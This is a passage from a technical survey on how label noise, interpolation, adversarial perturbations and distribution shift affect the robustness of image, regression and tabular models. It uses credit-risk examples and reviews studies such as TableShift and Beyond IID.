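In one experiment, Sanyal and colleagues used noisy copies of two images, a handwritten 0 and a handwritten 1, as training data. With enough pixel noise, a network could memorise flipped labels. Over a range of flip rates, its test error then stayed near zero while its adversarial error rose sharply. The network fitted the wrong labels late in training, and adversarial examples were much rarer before then, which is an argument for early stopping.

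Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, dropped the assumption about groups and proved that, for data within a bounded region, any interpolating classifier has an adversarial error of at least 25% once the training set is large enough. The required size grows with the number of small balls needed to cover the data. If $d$ predictors each run from 0 to 1 and the adversary may change each by up to 0.1, covering the whole range takes $10^d$ balls. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the theorem would require about 660,000 cases for two predictors and an impossible number for twenty, unless the data are concentrated in a small part of that range.

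No proof can do much better without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal constructed data for which some interpolating classifiers stay almost completely robust, even when the sample size grows exponentially with the number of predictors. Yet networks trained on 50,000 digits with wrong labels are already vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal suspect this is because the way networks fit data spreads each wrong label over a wider region than necessary.

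Real labelling mistakes seem to harm robustness less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to interpolate CIFAR images labelled by majority vote among three human annotators. About 9% of the labels were wrong for CIFAR-10 and 40% for CIFAR-100. On both datasets, the adversarial error was lower than with the same share of uniformly random mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with human mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. The annotators mostly mislabelled unusual images, which have few others near them. A bank's model might likewise lose less robustness if clerks mislabel mainly unusual files, but not if they mislabel mainly those of typical applicants.

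### Interpolation in regression

The same problem can arise in linear regression with more predictors than cases. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) studied the regression with the shortest weight vector among those that fit the training data exactly. They proved that, as the training set grows, its clean error can approach the best achievable level while its adversarial error grows without limit, even though the true relationship in their setting is robust.

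Suppose 1,000 cases have random errors of size $\sigma$ in their outcomes, and a model fits these errors using 100,000 weak predictors, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The weights on these predictors have a combined length of about $10\sigma$. Because the predictors vary so little, the weights add an error of only about $0.1\sigma$ to a typical prediction from unperturbed inputs. But an adversary who changes the predictors by a vector of length 0.1 can move the prediction by $0.1\times10\sigma=\sigma$. A random change of the same length typically moves it by $0.003\sigma$.

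The adversary in this example can change a weak predictor by as many units as a strong one. If the limit were proportional to each predictor's standard deviation, as noise size is, a change of length 0.1 could move the prediction by at most $0.01\sigma$. The theorem is therefore alarming only where an adversary can push predictors far outside their usual range.

Hao and Zhang also require that there are effectively far more weak predictors than cases, that few predictors are strong, and that the random errors in the outcomes are not too small. Under further conditions, ridge regression doesn't remove the problem, because any penalty strong enough to keep the adversarial error bounded makes the clean error fall much more slowly as data accumulate, although the clean error may still fall to zero.

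Hao and Zhang note that without random errors in the outcomes, the interpolating weight vector is a projection of the true one, so it can't be longer. This limits the model's sensitivity, but a regularized model may still be more robust. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues proved this can happen in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021), for independent, normally distributed predictors and an adversary who can only make changes that leave the true outcome unchanged.

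A model that interpolates too few cases gives some weight to directions that have no effect on the outcome, and an adversary can change its predictions by moving the inputs along those directions. A ridge penalty shrinks this unneeded weight faster than it damages the useful weight, but the gain in robustness can be small. With twice as many predictors as cases and input changes of length 0.4, the formula of Donhauser and colleagues gives an adversarial error of 0.766 of the outcome's variance for interpolation and 0.746 for the best ridge penalty. The penalty also raises the error on unchanged inputs from 0.500 to about 0.52. Donhauser and colleagues also found that early stopping made small networks more robust on digit images from which they had removed doubtful labels.

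### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which fits the model to adversarially perturbed training cases with their correct labels. In linear regression, it penalizes a long weight vector $w$ much as ridge regression does, because the worst input change of length $e$ moves a prediction by $e\|w\|$.

The cost is lower accuracy on clean data. Sanyal and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of different lengths and measured its accuracy on unperturbed images:

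| Length of perturbations in training | None | 0.25 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 95.25% | 92.77% | 81.62% |
| Accuracy on training images | 99.98% | 97.23% | 86.03% |

They trace part of the loss to images the network no longer memorises. Some of these are mislabelled, so not memorising them is an advantage, but others are correctly labelled and just unusual, and the network then fails on similar images in the test set.

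Adversarial training does not reliably ignore wrong labels either. When Sanyal and colleagues randomized 15% of the handwritten-digit labels, the adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had randomized labels. But 15% of the standard training set is 9,000 images, so the network must have fitted most of the random labels.

Ford and colleagues found that training CIFAR-10 networks on either random noise or adversarial perturbations improved robustness to both. Noise training was better at raising tolerance to noise, while adversarial training produced the larger increase in the distance from an image to the nearest error. Neither method made the networks fully robust. A network trained with noise of standard deviation 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images.

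A noise test can also expose a defence that only appears to work. Many attacks use gradients, the slopes of the model's error with respect to its inputs, to find input changes that cause mistakes. If the gradients are close to zero, these attacks may fail even though small changes would still cause mistakes. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences with this fault, and none improved accuracy under random noise. The test takes little computation, whereas finding the exact distance to the nearest error is intractable for large networks.

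### Which changes are possible in a table

An image is still valid after every pixel changes slightly, but most small changes to a row of a table produce a record that could not exist. A change is admissible only if it leaves a valid record. For example, an applicant can't have 1.3 dependants or be 30% of the way from "university" to "graduate school", although a model that stores each category in its own 0/1 column would accept such values.

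Linked columns, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, also have to stay consistent, which can remove a weakness entirely. In the earlier example of two nearly identical income columns, a change of length $e$ can move the output of the model with weights $(11,-9)$ by up to $14.2e$, compared with $1.4e$ for the model with weights $(1,1)$. If the bank rejects applications in which the two incomes disagree, the adversary has to change both by the same amount, which moves either model's output by at most $1.4e$.

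Predictors also differ in how much effort they take to misreport. An applicant may be able to overstate an income that nobody checks with no effort, but can't misreport a balance that the bank itself records. The length of the change doesn't reflect this difference, so it is a poor measure of effort. If changing predictor $j$ by one unit takes effort $c_j$ and the efforts add up, an adversary with total effort $B$ can move a linear score by at most $B\max_j|w_j|/c_j$. A bank can lower this limit without changing the model by checking the predictor with the largest ratio.

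Finally, the change must not alter the correct answer. An applicant who pays off a debt to get a lower predicted risk has probably become less risky, so a model that then predicts a lower risk has not made a mistake.

Tests that ignore these restrictions overstate what an adversary can do. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) acknowledge this in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, which studies the detection of intrusions from tables of network traffic. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and direct control over its inputs, but they write that an intruder has neither in practice and that the features constrain one another. They cite earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection, and they consider simple changes made without knowledge of the model more practical. Such changes are closer to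 random noise than to worst-case perturbations.

### Simple and complex models under attack

elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks on one data set, varying the number of hidden layers from one to five and the number of features from 12 to 123. On average, attacks succeeded more often against deeper networks, and this held for all three attacks and all three activation functions (the fixed nonlinear functions in the units). More features also generally made attacks easier, as one would expect when an adversary may change each of them by a fixed amount. However, networks with 12 features were easier to attack than those with 30 at some attack strengths, and they were less accurate on clean data.

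The most robust design had one hidden layer, 30 features and ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the attacker could change every feature by half a standard deviation, fewer than 30% of attacks on this network succeeded. More than half succeeded against adversarially trained ReLU networks with four or five hidden layers and all 123 features. Because these networks also differ in depth and number of features, and no shallow network was adversarially trained, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

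The advantage of ReLU is also doubtful. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute it to gradient masking, because the slope of ReLU is exactly zero for negative inputs. Ford and colleagues found the same fault in failed defences, and all three attacks in the study rely on gradients. A test with random noise, or with an attack that needs no gradients, would help show whether ReLU networks are really more robust. The effect of depth is harder to dismiss, since it also appeared with the two activation functions whose slopes are never exactly zero.

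The deepest network reportedly lost the least confidence under attack, with confidence defined as the predicted probability of the correct class. This is puzzling, because an attack that overturns a confident correct prediction has to lower that probability a lot. The figures may instead refer to the probability of whichever class the network chose.

A second study of intrusion detection also reports better adversarial robustness with smaller models. In *Robust and Explainable Divide-and-Conquer Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Zhou, Hamlen and colleagues (2026) split the task into subproblems simple enough for models such as decision trees, and report models up to 257 times smaller. The gain in robustness could come from how they divided the task as well as from the size of the models.

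Experiments on images often find that more complex models are more robust. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that more complex classifiers tended to be more robust to most attacks, though simpler ones could do better against an attack that uses only the model's output scores. Gradient masking in the complex models could produce this pattern, but there is also a geometric reason why robustness might require complexity.

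Sanyal and colleagues use groups of cases centred on a grid to illustrate how a more complex boundary can be more robust. One class is centred on points such as (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the other on points such as (0, 1) and (1, 2). A straight line separates the classes but passes about 0.35 from every centre. A staircase-shaped boundary stays 0.5 away from every centre, the largest distance possible. In their experiments, adversarially trained networks had visibly more complex boundaries than ordinary ones.

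A decision tree also produces a staircase, although ordinary training does not favour placing the steps halfway between the groups. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's exhaustive checks of boosted trees gave mixed results too, with shallower trees more robust on the vehicle data and deeper ones more robust on the digits. Extra detail in the boundary makes an attack easier if it forms pockets around individual training cases, and harder if it keeps the boundary away from regions where cases are common.

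## Random noise and distribution shift

A clerk's error and an applicant's lie each change one person's record. In a distribution shift, the bank gets different kinds of applicants, or the same kinds of applicants behave differently. A perturbation test reveals little about either kind of shift, because it starts from old cases and keeps their old outcomes.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

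Suppose a bank trains its model in one region, where 8% of borrowers default, and then opens branches in another. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) distinguishes three ways the new data can differ.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the predictors changes. For example, the new branches might attract more people on low incomes, while applicants with the same records default at the same rate as before.

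In label shift, the share of each outcome changes. For example, 16% of borrowers might default in the new region. In the strict form, the new defaulters resemble the old ones, as do the repayers, and only their proportions change. The model's AUC then stays the same, because AUC compares one defaulter with one repayer at a time. But the predicted risks are too low, and an applicant with a predicted risk of 8% has an actual risk of 16%.

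In concept shift, the relationship between predictors and outcome changes. If the region's main employer closes, the default rate among people with a recorded income of 50,000 might rise from 8% to 12%.

Gardner and colleagues note that real shifts are almost always an unknown mixture of all three.

### What added noise can reach

Adding noise with a standard deviation 5% of the predictor's hardly changes the predictor's distribution. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000, the noise raises that to about 20,025 and leaves the average unchanged. The test therefore covers only incomes within a few thousand of those in the data. If nobody in the data earns less than 15,000, the test gives no information about applicants who earn 8,000. A boosted model gives these applicants the same prediction as its lowest income group, while a logistic regression extends its fitted curve to lower incomes.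 Either could be right, and adding noise to the existing cases can't show which.

Perturbation tests are even less able to measure robustness to concept shift, a change in the relationship between predictors and outcome. The tester keeps the recorded outcomes, so the old relationship still holds in the noisy data, though the noise blurs it somewhat. A logistic regression with small coefficients would pass almost any perturbation test, but its predictions would still be badly wrong if a recession doubled the default rate.

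### When a nonlinear rule fails to transfer

Lin and colleagues ask when a linear model predicts better than a flexible one after a move to a new environment, such as another region or period. Their preprint of October 2026 is theoretical and contains no experiments. Its main result, Proposition 1, compares a training environment $s$ with a new environment $t$ under four assumptions:

1. The predictors $X$ have the same distribution in both environments.
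2. The same set of linear rules is available in both.
3. The average outcome for given predictors is $\ell(X)+g_s(X)$ in the first environment and $\ell(X)+g_t(X)$ in the second. The linear part $\ell$ is the same in both, and the nonlinear parts have no linear component left in them.
4. Individual outcomes differ from these averages only by random errors with mean zero at every $X$.

Together, the assumptions describe a concept shift that affects only the nonlinear part of the relationship.

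Suppose the flexible model has learned $\ell+g_s$ perfectly and the linear model has learned $\ell$ perfectly. In the new environment, the linear model misses $g_t$, while the flexible model is off by $g_t-g_s$. Write $\|g\|^2$ for the mean square of a function and $\langle g_s,g_t\rangle$ for the average product of two. The flexible model's squared error minus the linear model's is

$$\|g_t-g_s\|^2-\|g_t\|^2=\|g_s\|^2-2\langle g_s,g_t\rangle .$$

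The linear model therefore does better when

$$A=\frac{\langle g_s,g_t\rangle}{\|g_s\|^2}<\frac12 .$$

For example, suppose a bank predicts what percentage of each loan it will lose, and its borrowers fall into three equally common groups with low, middle and high incomes. In the first region, many middle earners work for one very secure employer, but the bank doesn't record borrowers' employers. Losses are two percentage points below the best straight-line fit in the middle group and one point above it in each of the others. This nonlinear part has a mean square of $(1+4+1)/3=2$.

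In the second region, the employer is less important, and the same pattern appears at $k$ times its original strength. In this example $A$ equals $k$, and the two models have these errors beyond the unpredictable part:

| Strength $k$ in the new region | Linear model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
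| −0.5 | 0.50 | 4.50 |

At $k=0.4$, the true dip in the middle group is 0.8 points. The linear model leaves it out and is wrong by 0.8, while the flexible model subtracts two points and is wrong by 1.2.

The employer in this example illustrates how Lin and colleagues think such rules arise. Income is partly a proxy for job security, which nobody recorded, and the relationship between the two varies by region. A missing predictor doesn't cause this problem if its relationship to the recorded predictors stays the same.

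The bank can shrink the nonlinear part instead of keeping it whole or dropping it, as with fine detail under input noise. Multiplying $g_s$ by $A$ gives the lowest error in the new region. At $k=0.4$, a model with 40% of the original dip would have lower error there than both models in the table. Lin and colleagues likewise recommend treating complexity as a matter of degree, with shallow trees or models with only a few interactions as intermediate options.

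With finite data, both models also contain estimation error. Let $V_F$ and $V_L$ be the average squared estimation errors of the flexible and the linear model. The linear model then has the lower expected error when

$$A<\frac12+\frac{V_F-V_L}{2\|g_s\|^2}.$$

If $V_F=0.9$ and $V_L=0.1$ in the example, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A pattern that keeps 60% of its strength would then be worth using if the bank knew it exactly, but not if the bank had to estimate it this imprecisely. If the difference between $V_F$ and $V_L$ exceeded $\|g_s\|^2$, the threshold would be above 1, and an ordinary test set would show that the flexible model predicts worse than the simpler one even in the region where the bank trained it.

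The formula assumes that the estimation errors are, on average, unrelated to the parts of the relationship that each model misses. Lin and colleagues call this a strong simplification, especially for flexible models. They also point out that good regularization can keep $V_F$ small.

### Why this is a different threshold from the one for noise

Input noise has the same one-half threshold because the algebra is the same, but it reduces a component's alignment for a different reason. Noise mainly harms fine detail, and the pattern in the three income groups is a single gentle bend. A comparable bend in a normally distributed predictor, the degree-2 Hermite polynomial, keeps 99.75% of its alignment at a noise size of 5%. A change of region could leave 40% of the alignment, remove it entirely or reverse it, and this could not be predicted from the fitted function. Lin and colleagues similarly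 caution that artificial noise may test a different kind of robustness from the one that matters in practice.

### When linear models lose their advantage

The proposition favours linear models only because it assumes the linear part is stable. If the nonlinear part is stable, leaving it out is underfitting. For example, Lin and colleagues note that if the average outcome follows $\sin(X)$ in every environment, a suitable nonlinear model with enough data will be more accurate than a linear one.

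Linear relationships can shift too. If higher incomes go with lower losses in one region and higher losses in another, a linear model fitted in the first region will have the wrong slope for the second.

A linear model can fail even when the relationship between the predictor and the outcome doesn't change. Suppose the outcome is always $x^2$. If the predictor is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the best straight line has a slope of 1, but if it is evenly spread between 1 and 2, the best slope is 3. A line fitted on the first range predicts 1.83 at $x=2$, where the true value is 4. This is pure covariate shift, which assumption 1 excludes.

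Whether linear models have an advantage in practice therefore depends on which parts of real relationships tend to change, which can't be deduced from the proposition.

### Does robustness to noise predict robustness to shift?

The largest test of this question, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), evaluated 204 image classifiers under artificial changes, such as noise, blur and adversarial perturbations, and on unmodified images from new sources. One source was ImageNetV2, which reproduces the standard ImageNet test set with new photographs.

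They first separated robustness from accuracy. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% on the new images and another from 90% to 76%. The second loses far more but is still slightly more accurate. They therefore estimated how accurate an ordinary model with a given standard accuracy would be on the new images. A model's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on those images exceeds that estimate.

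Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial perturbations. But there was little effective robustness on ImageNetV2 to predict, because standard accuracy almost completely determined accuracy on that dataset. Even the best of the high-accuracy models exceeded the accuracy predicted from their standard accuracy by only about two points. Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions for the other natural shifts.

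There were exceptions. Neighbouring video frames differ only slightly, so they are the natural shift most like a perturbation test. On the worst of several neighbouring frames, adversarially trained models exceeded the estimate by an average of 6.7 points in one collection and 4.9 in another. But these models were less accurate to begin with, and on average they did worse on those frames than comparable models without adversarial training. On a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, models trained on artificially altered images exceeded the estimate by 11.2 points.

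Taori and colleagues found that blur and brightness changes predicted performance on new collections better than most other corruptions did, although training on them did little to improve that performance. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) introduced a method for selecting corruptions, and its selections predicted robustness to natural changes better than the existing corruption benchmarks did.

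Some artificial tests may still be informative despite the low correlation for an average over many corruptions, but a tester needs evidence that a particular kind of noise resembles the expected shift. That evidence is scarcer for tabular data, because the main benchmarks of tabular shift did not also measure how the same models respond to noise.

### Subgroups: a mild form of shift

A model can do well on average but badly for one group of people, and it will then do worse overall wherever that group is more common. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022), Gardner, Popović and Schmidt compared 17 kinds of model on eight tabular datasets, using more than 340,000 configurations. They divided each dataset into four groups by two attributes, such as race and sex, and recorded each model's accuracy on its worst group.

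Boosted trees and random forests matched or beat the methods designed for fairness or robustness. When each kind of model was at its most accurate overall, none of the others, including logistic regression (the simplest), had significantly better worst-group accuracy than the trees. Two specialised methods had higher worst-group accuracy on one table each, but neither difference was statistically significant.

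The experiments did not identify the cause, but Gardner and colleagues think the likely explanation is the trees' good overall performance, since overall and worst-group accuracy were closely correlated (median correlation 0.87). All the groups were present in the training data, so the experiments tested robustness to a different mix of the same groups, not to a new population.

### Benchmarks with new populations

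TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner and colleagues published in 2023, tests models on populations absent from their training data. Each of its 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks has a held-out group, such as another region, type of school or level of poverty. For the best tuned boosted model, accuracy fell by between 1.25 percentage points (predicting income in a new region) and 34.49 points (predicting pupils' answers in new schools). On HELOC, a dataset on home-equity credit repayment, it fell by 22.58 points. The benchmark includes only tasks on which good models had a significant gap in accuracy between familiar and new groups, so these drops are not typical of all shifts.

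None of the 19 methods consistently beat boosted trees. Models that were more accurate on familiar cases also tended to be more accurate on unfamiliar ones, with a correlation of 0.81 across models and tasks. Methods designed for robustness mostly reduced the gap between the two by doing worse on familiar cases. The comparison included no linear model, so it doesn't establish whether a simple model would have been more robust.

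Changes in the share of each outcome correlated with the size of the gap at about 0.7. This is partly because performance was measured by accuracy. A model that predicts repayment for everybody is 92% accurate when 8% of borrowers default, but only 70% accurate when 30% do.

AUC avoids this problem, which may explain why a later study found much smaller gaps. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine foundation models on three of the TableShift tasks, including HELOC. AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060. It fell most when predicting blood lead levels in children at a different level of household poverty than in the training data, and least when predicting voter turnout in the American South.

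Models with a higher AUC on familiar cases again tended to have a higher AUC on unfamiliar ones, but Loza and colleagues found no sign that foundation models are especially resistant to shift. The HELOC gaps are imprecise because the test set of familiar cases has only 278 rows, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.03 or more. The study also included no linear or tree-based models for comparison.

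*Beyond IID* (2026) does include a linear model. Its benchmark, BeyondArena, contains 142 tables. For 21 of them the test cases come from a later period than the training cases, for 18 they come from new groups such as other hospitals or customers, and for the other 103 the split is random. The results use Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss:

| Model, tuned and ensembled unless noted | Elo |
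|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1283 |
| TabPFN-2.6 (foundation model, untuned) | 1224 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1208 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1138 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 889 |

By these ratings, the linear model would beat CatBoost on about 14% of tables. But the ratings combine all the tables, most of which have random splits. RealMLP also ranked first on the later-period tables alone and on the new-group tables alone. With only 18 new-group tables, just 5% of the pairwise differences between methods on them were statistically significant.

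On a marketing table where the test data came from a later period than the training data, the linear model had an error of 0.375, compared with 0.352 for LightGBM, another boosted-tree model, and 0.348 for TabM, a neural network. This is only one table, and the errors varied by about 0.04 between test periods.

Foundation models did worse relative to other models when tested on groups absent from the training data. *Beyond IID* found that testing on new groups worsened the best foundation model's rank by about six places out of 28, after accounting for table size and other properties. Testing on a later period than the training data had no clear effect on its rank.

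Some of this weakness may be fixable. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports that TabPFN scored 79.6 on average but 66.8 in the worst subgroup, on three data sets that appear to come from US states. Two versions of an adaptation method raised the worst-subgroup score to 71.1 and 77.2 and changed the average by no more than half a point. However, the first version lowered the worst-subgroup score by six points on one of the three data sets.

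The tabular results give little support for choosing a linear model as general protection against distribution shift. They don't contradict Proposition 1, because none of these studies measured whether the nonlinear parts of the models kept their alignment.

### Holding out a period, a site or a population

A bank can measure a model's robustness to distribution shift by training it on some years or regions and testing it on a year or region left out of training. The held-out data contain whatever changed, including new combinations of predictors, different default rates and different ways of measuring income, whereas a perturbation test contains only the changes the tester thought of.

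A random split can hide these changes even when the data contain them. *Beyond IID* repeated its tests on two tables whose rows belong to groups, this time splitting the rows at random so that the same group could appear in both training and test data. Almost every model's error dropped to about zero on one table, and the ranking of the models changed substantially on both. A bank would have the same problem if loans to one customer appeared in both training and test data.

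The right split depends on how the bank will use the model. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two analysts with the same table of transactions. The one looking for fraud among past transactions can split them at random, but the one trying to stop future fraud has to test on a later period.

Lin and colleagues recommend comparing models of gradually increasing complexity on each held-out environment and reporting the worst result as well as the average. The bank can also estimate the alignment $A$ in each environment by regressing the linear model's errors on the flexible model's predictions minus the linear model's, without an intercept. If the coefficient is below one half, the linear model has the lower squared error in that environment. This holds exactly on the held-out cases, whatever the distribution of the predictors. The coefficient is also the best factor by which to shrink the extra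 detail.

The number of environments limits what the bank can learn, however many loans it has. An archive with ten million loans and one recession contains only one example of how a recession affects the model. For stronger evidence, Lin and colleagues suggest fixing the competing models and then waiting for outcomes in an environment nobody has seen yet.

A held-out test also shows that performance has fallen, but not why. Checking several scores can narrow down the cause. If AUC is steady but the predicted risks are all too low, a higher default rate is a likely explanation, and recalibrating the model may be enough. If AUC falls as well, the analyst can add noise to the old test data at the error rate found in the new region's files to see how much of the fall this reproduces.
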